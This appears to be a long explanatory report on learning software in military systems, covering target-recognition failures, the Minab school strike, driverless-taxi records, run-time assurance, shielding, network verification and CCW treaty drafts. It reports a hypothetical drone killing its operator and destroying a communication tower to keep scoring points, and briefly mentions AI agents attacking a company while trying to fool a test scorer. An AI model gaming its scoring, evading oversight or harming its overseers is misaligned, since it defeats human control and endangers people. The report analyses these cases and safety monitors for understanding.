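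Later that month, several of these drones flew together under Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI. The company gave the date of the flight as 26 October, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that the drones also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI had worked on the X-62A programme too, but it is not publicly established how much of Hivemind's behaviour on this flight came from learning.

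A demonstration shows that software can do a task, but not how often it fails. Experience with these drones in complicated settings is also very recent. Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that their first large exercise was still to come in September 2026.

### Recognising targets when the picture changes

In 2021, US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The software had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong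 training data.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is more worrying than the low accuracy. Confidence is useful to an operator only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A commander who lets such software nominate targets only when its confidence is above 85% would expect at most 15 wrong nominations in every 100. If the software gave every answer with 90% confidence and only a quarter were right, 75 in every 100 would be wrong, and the threshold would filter out none of them.

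This is the clearest military example of a frozen system failing under distribution shift, but it is thinly documented. Simpson gave rounded figures, and it is unclear how many pictures the test used. Simpson also described two changes at once, to the viewing angle and the number of missiles, so outsiders cannot tell which one caused the failure.

Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform, has shown a similar weakness. It correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current version.

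Learned target recognition has had much more exposure in Ukraine to an enemy trying to defeat it. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, when troops and vehicles are in the open. At his company and every other Ukrainian drone company the reporter spoke to, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

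Matviyuk's figure is a manufacturer's estimate and covers only missed targets. Overlooking a camouflaged tank does not endanger civilians. Judging the danger to them would require knowing how often the software marks a civilian vehicle as a target. No reliable public figure exists for that in Ukraine, but the companies insist on a human operator, which suggests that they do not consider the rate low enough to do without one.

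People can also blame a learned system for an error it did not cause. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The US military's Maven system generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets. More than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

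The available evidence suggests that old data caused the error. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from intelligence that predated the school. Former military officials also blamed human-curated data that nobody had updated. Later reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, traced the error to ageing databases and a missed note identifying the site as a school.

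If this account is right, the system worked as intended on a wrong entry, and no recogniser mistook a school for a barracks. Learning may still have contributed indirectly, because software that helps a force hit more than 1,000 targets in a day leaves people less time to check each one. In March 2026, Congress was still waiting for an official explanation.

### Driverless taxis

No military system that uses machine learning has a public record comparable to that of driverless taxis. These taxis use machine learning to recognise their surroundings and, increasingly, to choose how to drive. Developers train each version of the software before releasing it.

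Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, had logged 127 million miles without a person at the wheel by September 2025. By its own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it draws its crash counts from reports that US regulators require. The record is strong evidence that software with learned parts can behave safely on streets where conditions change from day to day.

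The record is still too short to settle the question of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles driven. Even if a fleet drove 127 million miles without a death, we could only conclude by the rule of three that its death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national average. The 21 fighter flights are certainly too few to answer the same question.

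Unusual events have caused trouble even for self-driving cars that perform well on average. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Such requests are normally rare, and staff answer them quickly. During the power cut, many arrived at once, and cars waiting for an answer blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

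A more serious failure happened in the same city in October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. The designers had programmed it to pull over after a crash because that is usually the safe thing to do.

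Both failures came from safety measures that suited normal conditions. Weapons that refer doubtful cases to an operator could fail as Waymo's cars did if jamming or smoke made hundreds of them do so at once. However, taxis drive in mapped cities where hardly anyone is trying to make them crash, so their low crash rates are no substitute for evidence from war.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

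In May 2023, the US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated drone. It earned points for destroying enemy air-defence missiles, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In Hamilton's story, the drone killed the operator for preventing it from earning points. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a real simulation.

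Hamilton soon said that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment and the Air Force had never run such a simulation, though he considered the outcome plausible. The US military also denied that the test had taken place. Improve the News' *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator* relays the view that the Air Force had tried to obscure the facts, but supports it only with a "hypothetical" attack. No record of the simulation has become public.

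Hamilton argued for trusting automation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He pointed out that at least 17 F-16 pilots had died in avoidable collisions in the 14 years before the military required software that prevents them.

Even if the story had been true, the drone would have been pursuing a goal that people gave it, not one it set itself. In the story, it attacked whatever kept it from earning more points. The failure would have been in the scoring, as with the CoastRunners boat that circled in a lagoon, combined with a dangerous sub-goal. Although the story is not an observation, it fairly illustrates why penalizing one bad method leaves others open.

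### Gaps in the record

Much of the information outsiders would need is secret. The full report on the Patriot shootdowns is classified, and even the people who wrote it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Armed forces also have reasons to hide failure rates, which an enemy might exploit. The lack of public information is therefore not evidence of either hidden disasters or safety.

The public record is skewed. Companies announce first flights and successful manoeuvres, while failures usually become public after someone has died or when an official chooses to mention one. The 2021 targeting test is known because a general used it as a warning. Many similar tests, with better or worse results, may have gone unreported.

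The public cases also seldom include the number of uses. Without it, readers can't tell whether a handful of failures came from a safe system that armed forces use constantly or a dangerous one that they hardly use. Comparisons with what the system replaces are equally rare. A US National Academies committee that studied the testing of Air Force AI expected users to judge such systems against the performance they had before AI. Maven's 60% against the analysts' 84% is one of the few public comparisons, and it omits the time each took.

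None of the cases documented here fits the claim that a learning machine will set its own goals. The MH-96 became unstable while controlling an aircraft, NASA's network failed to learn a correction, and the Air Force's recogniser made errors on the task its developers had trained it to do. The closest real case is still the July 2026 attack on another company by OpenAI's agents. They were trying to fool a test's scorer, and they too were pursuing a result that people had set.

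This record supports the defence researchers' position on the machines they have mostly built so far, but it is weaker evidence about general-purpose agents. A recogniser that only labels pictures, or a controller that only moves an aircraft's tail, cannot make plans or acquire new means, so its record could hardly have included a case of a machine adopting its own goal. Agents that can do those things have been in military use only briefly, and mostly on classified networks.

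## Engineering limits on what a learning system can do

A fixed objective only ranks actions, so engineers who need to rule something out have to add a separate limit, like the patrol boat's perimeter. Testing can rarely show that such a limit will hold. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show a rate that low, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years of flying day and night.

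Engineers therefore try to prove that the limit holds. They can put a verified monitor around the learned system, remove unsafe actions from its choices, prove facts about its trained parameters, or restrict what else it can learn.

### A monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance divides control between a primary controller and a simpler program that engineers have verified. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or even a person, does the job as well as it can. The simpler program checks every command and replaces any that would break a safety limit.

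It is not enough for the monitor to check whether the vehicle has already broken the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but its brakes can no longer prevent it. The monitor has to keep the car within the smaller set of situations from which it can still stop. If the brakes slow the car by a metres per second every second and the wall is d metres away, its speed v must satisfy

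v ≤ √(2ad).

Suppose an unmanned lorry can brake at 4 metres per second squared and is 50 metres from a wall. Its highest safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 50), or 20 metres per second. A monitor lets the learned software drive below that speed and applies the brakes when the lorry reaches it. The calculation depends only on distance, speed and brakes, so it holds whatever the software has learned.

Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when the primary controller changes. That partly answers the objection that in-field learning makes earlier tests worthless. The driving software could change every minute without affecting the proof that the lorry will stop before the wall. But the proof covers only the stopping, so the lorry could still deliver its load to the wrong village. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that engineers who use run-time assurance still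 need some confidence in the primary controller.

### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, monitors a human pilot, and it works as follows:

1. *Monitor.* The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity.
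2. *Limit.* It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. *Switch.* If the predicted path meets the buffer, the software takes control and flies the recovery.
4. *Return.* Once the aircraft will clear the ground, the pilot gets control back.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

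Counts of such rescues differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while the manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The laboratory, which promotes the system, says 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. Even if they are too high, the individual rescues are strong evidence that a simple monitor can correct a far more complex controller.

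The developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It must stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, for example, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose its protection. Commanders might likewise disable a limit on a weapon if it kept blocking attacks they considered justified.

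### Removing unsafe actions before the choice

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, including during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. In one, the shield removes unsafe actions and the learner chooses from the rest. In the other, the learner chooses first, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

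One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner has to save energy by opening and closing the inlet valve, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The shield must account for the worst case. If the valve opens at 93 litres and nobody draws water, the tank may hold 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres before the valve can close again. At 94 litres it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres. Between these levels, the learner can look for the cheapest way to run the heater.

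Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields prevent every violation as long as the environment behaves as their model allows. They also prove that the shields forbid no more than necessary. The guarantee holds however demand for water varies between 0 and 1 litre per second. But if someone fits a larger pipe that lets in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102 and overflow the tank, even with the shield working as designed.

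The shield also has to stay in place after training. When it replaces an unsafe action, developers may give the learner the score for the safe replacement, so training does not discourage the unsafe choice. A penalty would, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the finished policy may still include unsafe actions. An army that removed a drone's shield after training to save computing power could therefore be left with a drone that had never learned to avoid the danger.

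*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for simple grid games in which an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. The software computes the shield once, before training, on the assumption that the pursuer makes the moves that are worst for the agent. That assumption suits war better than an average over past opponents would. The program that defines the game can also generate an exact model of it, but no such program exists for a battlefield. The pursuer in the game can only move between squares, so it cannot jam a sensor or put out a decoy.

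### Proving facts about one trained network

Monitors and shields treat the learned part as a black box. Network verification instead uses the trained parameters to prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a given range.

Suppose one unit of a network computes 2x − y and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y is between 0.5 and 1.1, so the unit never outputs zero for any of these infinitely many inputs. Verification tools calculate such ranges for units throughout the network. When a range includes both negative and positive numbers, the tools may have to check two cases, and each such unit can double the number of combinations. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential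 growth as the main obstacle to checking large networks.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. The researchers tried it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table larger than two gigabytes, and developers were considering replacing the table with 45 small networks of 300 units each. They had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible input.

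The researchers proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead within a specified range of conditions. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable. So people can write a property that doesn't match what they want, just as they can with an objective, and a proof only shows that the network has the property they wrote.

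These proofs were slow in 2017, when checking one property on 41 networks took about 110 hours in total and the method ran out of time on four others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. An army that retrained a network of this size could therefore repeat the proofs after every update.

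The tools can also handle some much larger networks. The winner answered all 18 questions about whether slight changes to some or all of an image's pixels could change the classification given by an image recogniser with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A proof that they can't shows that the classification is stable, but it may still be wrong. In the same competition, the best tool answered all 200 stability questions about two small vision transformers, a type of image network, even though these networks misclassified about two in five ordinary test pictures.

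Progress has been uneven. On a set of deliberately difficult image networks, the winner answered only 38 of 60 questions within the time limit. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, it found harmful pixel changes in 36 of 45 cases and proved stability in none, although one of the networks correctly identified 96% of ordinary German signs. A target recogniser could also be accurate on average and still have provable weak points.

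Verification can cover some kinds of distribution shift. In one test, one network slanted pictures of handwritten digits and another read them. Several tools checked 72 sets of these pictures. They proved that the reading network made no errors on 64 sets and found errors in the other eight. But the proofs apply only to pictures that the slanting network can produce, and nobody has a network that can produce every change an enemy might make to a vehicle's appearance.

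The verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that separate software can check, so nobody would need to trust the tool that found them.

### Learning in flight within limits

A proof that assumes fixed parameters no longer applies once they change. Engineers can still allow some learning in the field if they restrict it to a few parameters whose effects they can analyse.

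O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, did this for a small drone. They trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions, then froze it. During flight, the software estimates the force of the wind as

f = φ(x) · a

where φ(x) is the frozen network's output for the drone's current motion and a is a short list of coefficients. The software keeps adjusting the coefficients to reduce errors in the drone's position and in the predicted force. O'Connell and colleagues warn that changing the whole network in flight could produce unpredictable outputs and make the drone unstable.

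The drone's training data included winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, but it also flew in winds of 12.1. In those stronger winds it strayed from its planned path by an average of 8.7 centimetres, compared with 21.6 for a standard controller and 10.1 for the best existing adaptive one. It had adapted to conditions outside its training data, though its average error in still air was only 2.9 centimetres.

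O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the controller is exponentially stable. In simplified form, this kind of guarantee limits the tracking error at time t to

error(t) ≤ C e^(−kt) + B.

The first term comes from the initial error and shrinks quickly. The second, B, remains because the learned model is imperfect and the wind keeps changing. B grows if the model fits the actual wind less well. Adjusting the coefficients cannot help if the wind is stronger than the motors.

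This learning is more controlled than in NASA's F-15 tests, where the network sometimes made the aircraft rock from side to side. It also doesn't affect where the drone goes, because other software supplies the path. If that path leads to the wrong target, the learning will only make the drone follow it more accurately.

### When the world differs from the model

These safety guarantees still apply when a learning weapon is in a situation unfamiliar to its learned part, provided the situation does not violate an assumption in the proof.

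| Method | Guarantee | Still holds if | Can fail if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance | The lorry stops before the wall | The driving software does something new | The road is icy |
| Shielding | The tank never overflows | Demand follows a new pattern within the assumed range | Water flows in faster than assumed |
| Network verification | The output meets a condition for a range of inputs | An input in that range never came up in testing | An input falls outside the range |
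| Restricted learning in flight | The drone stays close to its path | The wind is new but the model still fits it well | The wind is too strong for the motors |

Suppose ice halves the lorry's braking to 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 100 metres to stop, but the wall is 50 metres away. Engineers could plan for ice by limiting the speed to √(2 × 2 × 50), about 14 metres per second. The lorry would be safe on ice but slower on every dry road. Planning for worse conditions makes a guarantee more robust but usually reduces performance, and the guarantee still covers only the conditions the engineers anticipated.

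The ground-collision system benefits from an unusually stable environment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it relies on stored terrain data and the aircraft's position. Mountains stay in place and, unlike an enemy, do not use deception. The data could still omit a mast built after the last survey.

### Limits on position and limits on meaning

Instruments measure altitude with errors that engineers can estimate. If a drone must stay above 300 metres and its altimeter may be wrong by up to 20 metres, the monitor can enforce a minimum reading of 320. The same approach works for speed, distance, time and the number of shots fired.

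Software has to infer whether someone is a combatant from things that sensors can detect, such as clothing, movement or an object in the person's hand, because no instrument measures it directly. Verified software could guarantee that a weapon never fires while its recogniser's output is "civilian", but not that the output is correct. The weapon could follow this rule without exception and still kill a farmer carrying a spade whom the recogniser had misclassified as a combatant.

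Requiring the recogniser to be very confident does not solve this problem, because the same software produces the confidence score, which can be badly wrong, as it was in the US Air Force's 2021 targeting test. Some relevant facts may not be visible at all. For example, the law of war protects a soldier who has surrendered or is unconscious, but that soldier still wears the same uniform.

Adding more recognisers helps only if they fail in different ways. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies run-time assurance to the software that interprets sensor data, ordinary backup copies remain vulnerable to the faults that learned components share. Using different algorithms and kinds of sensor reduces this risk. A laser scanner may detect a person in the road whom a camera misses, but it won't show which side that person is on.

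People can sometimes replace a limit that depends on meaning, such as a ban on harming civilians, with a limit on position. A commander who knows that no civilians are in a stretch of sea can confine a weapon to that stretch for an hour, so the software only has to enforce coordinates and a time limit. Legal limits on area and duration work this way too. The commander's judgement about civilians still has to be right, and it can become outdated. A no-strike zone would have protected the school in Minab only if someone had entered the school in the database.

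Limits on position can fail too. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows with time. If it grows by 50 metres per minute, the monitor has to treat every boundary as 500 metres closer after ten minutes. The aircraft has less room to operate, but the limit still holds. A false navigation signal that the aircraft accepts as genuine is more dangerous, because the monitor does not allow for the extra error.

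### A safe state for a weapon

A monitor needs a safe action to switch to. Hobbs and colleagues mention that ground vehicles and some aircraft can stop, while fixed-wing aircraft can circle. For a weapon, the obvious fallback is not to fire. A loitering weapon that cannot identify a target can leave it alone, and often the only consequence is one missed attack.

Holding fire can do much more harm in air defence. In the earlier Patriot calculation, hypothetical software raised nine true alarms and about four false ones. If a monitor blocked all four false alarms but also two of the true ones, it would spare four friendly aircraft and let two missiles through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the missiles would hit, so a proof about the monitor cannot settle the question. The acceptable balance of errors also varies between other safety systems. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto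 GCAS, which must almost never intervene unnecessarily, with lift doors, which must almost never miss a person in the way.

An enemy may also trigger the fallback deliberately. If a weapon stops attacking whenever it loses its navigation signal, jamming can disarm it. If it refers doubtful cases to an operator, decoys can flood the operator with requests. Because a pilot is in the cockpit, Auto GCAS can stay inactive when one of its supporting systems fails. An unmanned weapon has only a remote operator, and the fault that triggered the fallback may also have cut the radio link.

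A weapon whose attack is called off in the air still has to come down somewhere, usually with its explosives on board, so it needs a safe place within reach. If the nearest empty area is 15 kilometres away and the weapon has fuel for 20, it can keep searching only while it has enough fuel to get there with a margin. A missile a few seconds from impact may have no safe place within reach. Any check that could call off the attack therefore has to happen while there is still a safe place to go, even though the weapon's sensors may get their clearest view of the target later.

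## Rules on learning after a weapon is activated

Engineers can prevent learning software from changing a weapon's search area, flying time or number of attacks, but no treaty on autonomous weapons requires them to. The closest thing to such a requirement is a clause on what a weapon may change in its own mission, which governments drafted at the CCW talks between 2024 and 2026.

### China's test of "evolution"

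China proposed early in the talks that learning should help define lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2018 working paper listed five basic characteristics of these weapons: lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution". A device evolves in this sense if it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities in a way "exceeding human expectations". In 2022 China used much the same list to describe the weapons it considered unacceptable.

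A weapon seems to need all five characteristics to meet the definition, which would make the definition very narrow. A manufacturer could then avoid it by fitting an off switch, however much the weapon learned. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because they could not stop it from attacking their own side.

The phrase "human expectations" is also hard to apply because it covers both harmless and serious surprises. A drone exceeds expectations if it learns an unforeseen route around a hill, but also if it is sent to attack tanks and starts attacking lorries. The later CCW drafts avoid this problem by referring to limits that people set for a mission, which a lawyer or engineer can write down beforehand.

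### The clause on mission parameters

Under the 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. This applies to any such change, "including through real-time machine learning". The text does not define mission parameters, but the preceding measure mentions limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements.

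Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to search one valley for radars for an hour. Under this wording, the weapon should not be able to move on to the next valley, stay for a second hour or add lorries to its targets unless a person steps in. Learning is only one way it might exceed those limits. The clause would also cover a hand-written rule that widened the search whenever the weapon found nothing. For the harbour patrol boat, the clause would protect the perimeter but would not fix a badly chosen score.

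Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports unease at an online consultation in January about the word "significantly" and the reference to machine learning, partly because AI systems receive continual updates. The draft contains no measure of significance, and the size of a change alone would be a poor one. Extending a search area by 500 metres may be trivial at sea but disastrous on land if the added area contains a hospital. Still, a clause with no qualifier might forbid a weapon to shift its boundary by a few metres to allow for navigation error, which a careful safety monitor should do.

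UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a June version of the text, a July draft report and a revised draft of 3 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch introduced the September draft by saying that it now used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Lawyers often call a fact material if it could affect a decision. On that reading, a change would be material if the commander might not have launched the weapon had she known about it. This is a better test than the size of the change, but only if states agree that "material" means this.

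Delegations kept negotiating the paragraphs on human control as a package that evening, and the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the end of the session on 4 September. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria later complained that a few delegations had made late changes, some of them fundamental. The December wording is therefore only a guide to the clause that states adopted.

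Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Navigation raises fewer problems than self-protection, which could mean dodging a missile or firing at whoever launched it. If the weapon fired back, it would be choosing a target that nobody had in mind when they authorised the mission.

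The final report contains less about opacity than the drafts did. The July draft required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep this requirement. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation at the September session pointed out that these terms have separate technical meanings, and said the important thing was for a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the four terms disappeared from the text altogether, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. In den Bosch told states the following week that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use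 and anticipated effects. That comes close to operational predictability, but it sets no standard for the software itself.

### Changes that stay within the limits

The clause deals with a weapon that changes its limits. For example, a commander might limit a loitering weapon to attacking up to four armoured vehicles within two hours, inside a square ten kilometres on each side. Much of what a system learns changes its behaviour without changing such limits.

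| What changes | Do the commander's limits change? | Does the December wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon searches beyond the square | Yes | Yes, if the change is significant |
| It learns to attack from the west instead of the east | No | No |
| It relearns what an armoured vehicle looks like | Not on paper | Unclear |
| A frozen language model on board reads that the enemy has armoured some buses | Not on paper | Unclear |
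| Developers retrain the recogniser between missions | No | No, because people make the change |

A new direction of attack can endanger civilians. If there are houses east of the target, a missile from the west that overshoots will hit them. A separate rule in the December draft covered such cases by prohibiting the use of LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A commander who had no idea how the weapon's tactics would develop could break that rule even if the weapon never left its square. The rule did not specify how much the weapon may learn before its effects become too hard to anticipate.

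The recogniser is hard to limit because people set the limit in words and software determines what the words cover. In den Bosch recorded the understanding that a weapon still counts as a LAWS if people choose only a category of targets and the system determines which objects fall into it. The category "armoured vehicles" can stay the same while retraining in the field changes which vehicles the weapon attacks. Whether that counts as a change of target type depends on how strictly the term is read. States could settle the matter by treating the tested version of the recogniser as part of the mission parameters, so that a weapon could learn to fly better during a mission but could not change what it recognises as a target.

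The language model is harder to cover because its parameters do not change. "Real-time machine learning" may not describe a system that only reads something new, although the word "including" leaves room for other ways of modifying a mission. If the model starts classifying buses as armoured vehicles, it changes what the limit means in practice through its context alone, as the logistics agent did with the note about the bridge. The December wording also does not specify whose intervention counts. Read literally, it could include that of an enemy who planted the report about the buses. A more realistic case is an operator who approves a list of proposed changes in a few seconds, which is an intervention whether or not he read the list.

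The ICRC wants to restore a restriction that would remove some of these cases. Earlier drafts limited LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. In August, the ICRC said it regretted the provision's removal. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Under the restriction, no bus could become a lawful target for an autonomous weapon, whatever the weapon learned about buses. The weapon could still mistake a bus for a tank, but it would no longer have to determine how the bus was being used.

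### When a learned change makes a weapon new

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are parties to it to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article does not define "new". A missile fitted with a different warhead plainly qualifies, but it is less obvious that a missile does when only its recogniser's parameters have changed overnight.

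Under the December draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This provision is broader than the clause on mission parameters because it would cover a retrained recogniser even if every limit stayed the same. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete "significant", which it said invited permissive readings. It also pointed out that legal review is already an obligation under Article 36 and should be more than a recommendation. By September the paragraph on reviews used "must", but Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol containing Article 36, said each country would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

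A threshold of significance is especially weak against gradual change. Suppose a recogniser wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles as military when lawyers first review it, and each monthly update adds 0.2 percentage points. No single update looks significant, but after a year the rate is 3.4%. Testers would probably miss each step too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 43,000 pictures of civilian vehicles for each version, compared with only about 600 for a rise from 1% to 3.4%. A review rule for learning weapons should therefore require comparing each version with the one lawyers last approved, but the December draft does not specify which comparison to make.

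Lawyers cannot review every update while a weapon is in the air, but they could approve in advance a range of changes that engineers have analysed. This is realistic for the small drone that adjusted a few coefficients to the wind, because its designers could prove how far it might stray from its path. It is much harder for a target-recognition system, because there is no comparable proof about which vehicles it may come to treat as military.

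Networks of weapons and sensors make it harder still to tell what has changed. In the final report, a LAWS is a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could cover assets that are not weapons, and perhaps subject them to Article 36 review, simply because they may feed information to an autonomous weapon. If so, retraining a surveillance drone's software could alter what a missile battery attacks without any change to the battery itself, and the drone's engineers might not know that they had modified a weapon.

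The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I either, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has its own rule on learned changes. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also requires retesting a system that has changed through learning, even if the mission's limits stay the same, so it covers cases that the CCW clause does not. The retesting rule favours frozen systems in practice, because an armed force cannot retest a weapon that changes from minute to minute.

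However, the directive is an internal instruction that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior-level review of new autonomous weapons for urgent military need. Its scope is also in dispute, as people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update to the definitions as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons.

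### Is existing law enough?

ThePrint reported in March that Russia, the United States and other states oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient. Russia told the other states in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, that LAWS could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The argument that existing law suffices has some force when applied to learning. The law of war covers every weapon regardless of its technology, and the December draft repeats this. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, so a commander may not use a weapon whose learning has made its effects impossible to limit. A badly drafted rule could also do damage, for instance by forbidding a drone to adapt to a broken propeller.

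The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. Besides restricting targets to military objectives by nature, it proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. The ban would apply whether or not a weapon learns after activation. Software has to infer whether a soldier is surrendering or wounded, and the ICRC would rather take the decision away from the software than regulate how well it learns.

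Existing law forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, but it does not specify when learning has changed a system so much that earlier evidence about its effects no longer applies. The Pentagon evidently thought it needed a rule for this, although the US government opposes a binding one. A common rule would matter most for states that have no such policy of their own, but other governments would have difficulty checking compliance because outsiders cannot see changes in a system's parameters.

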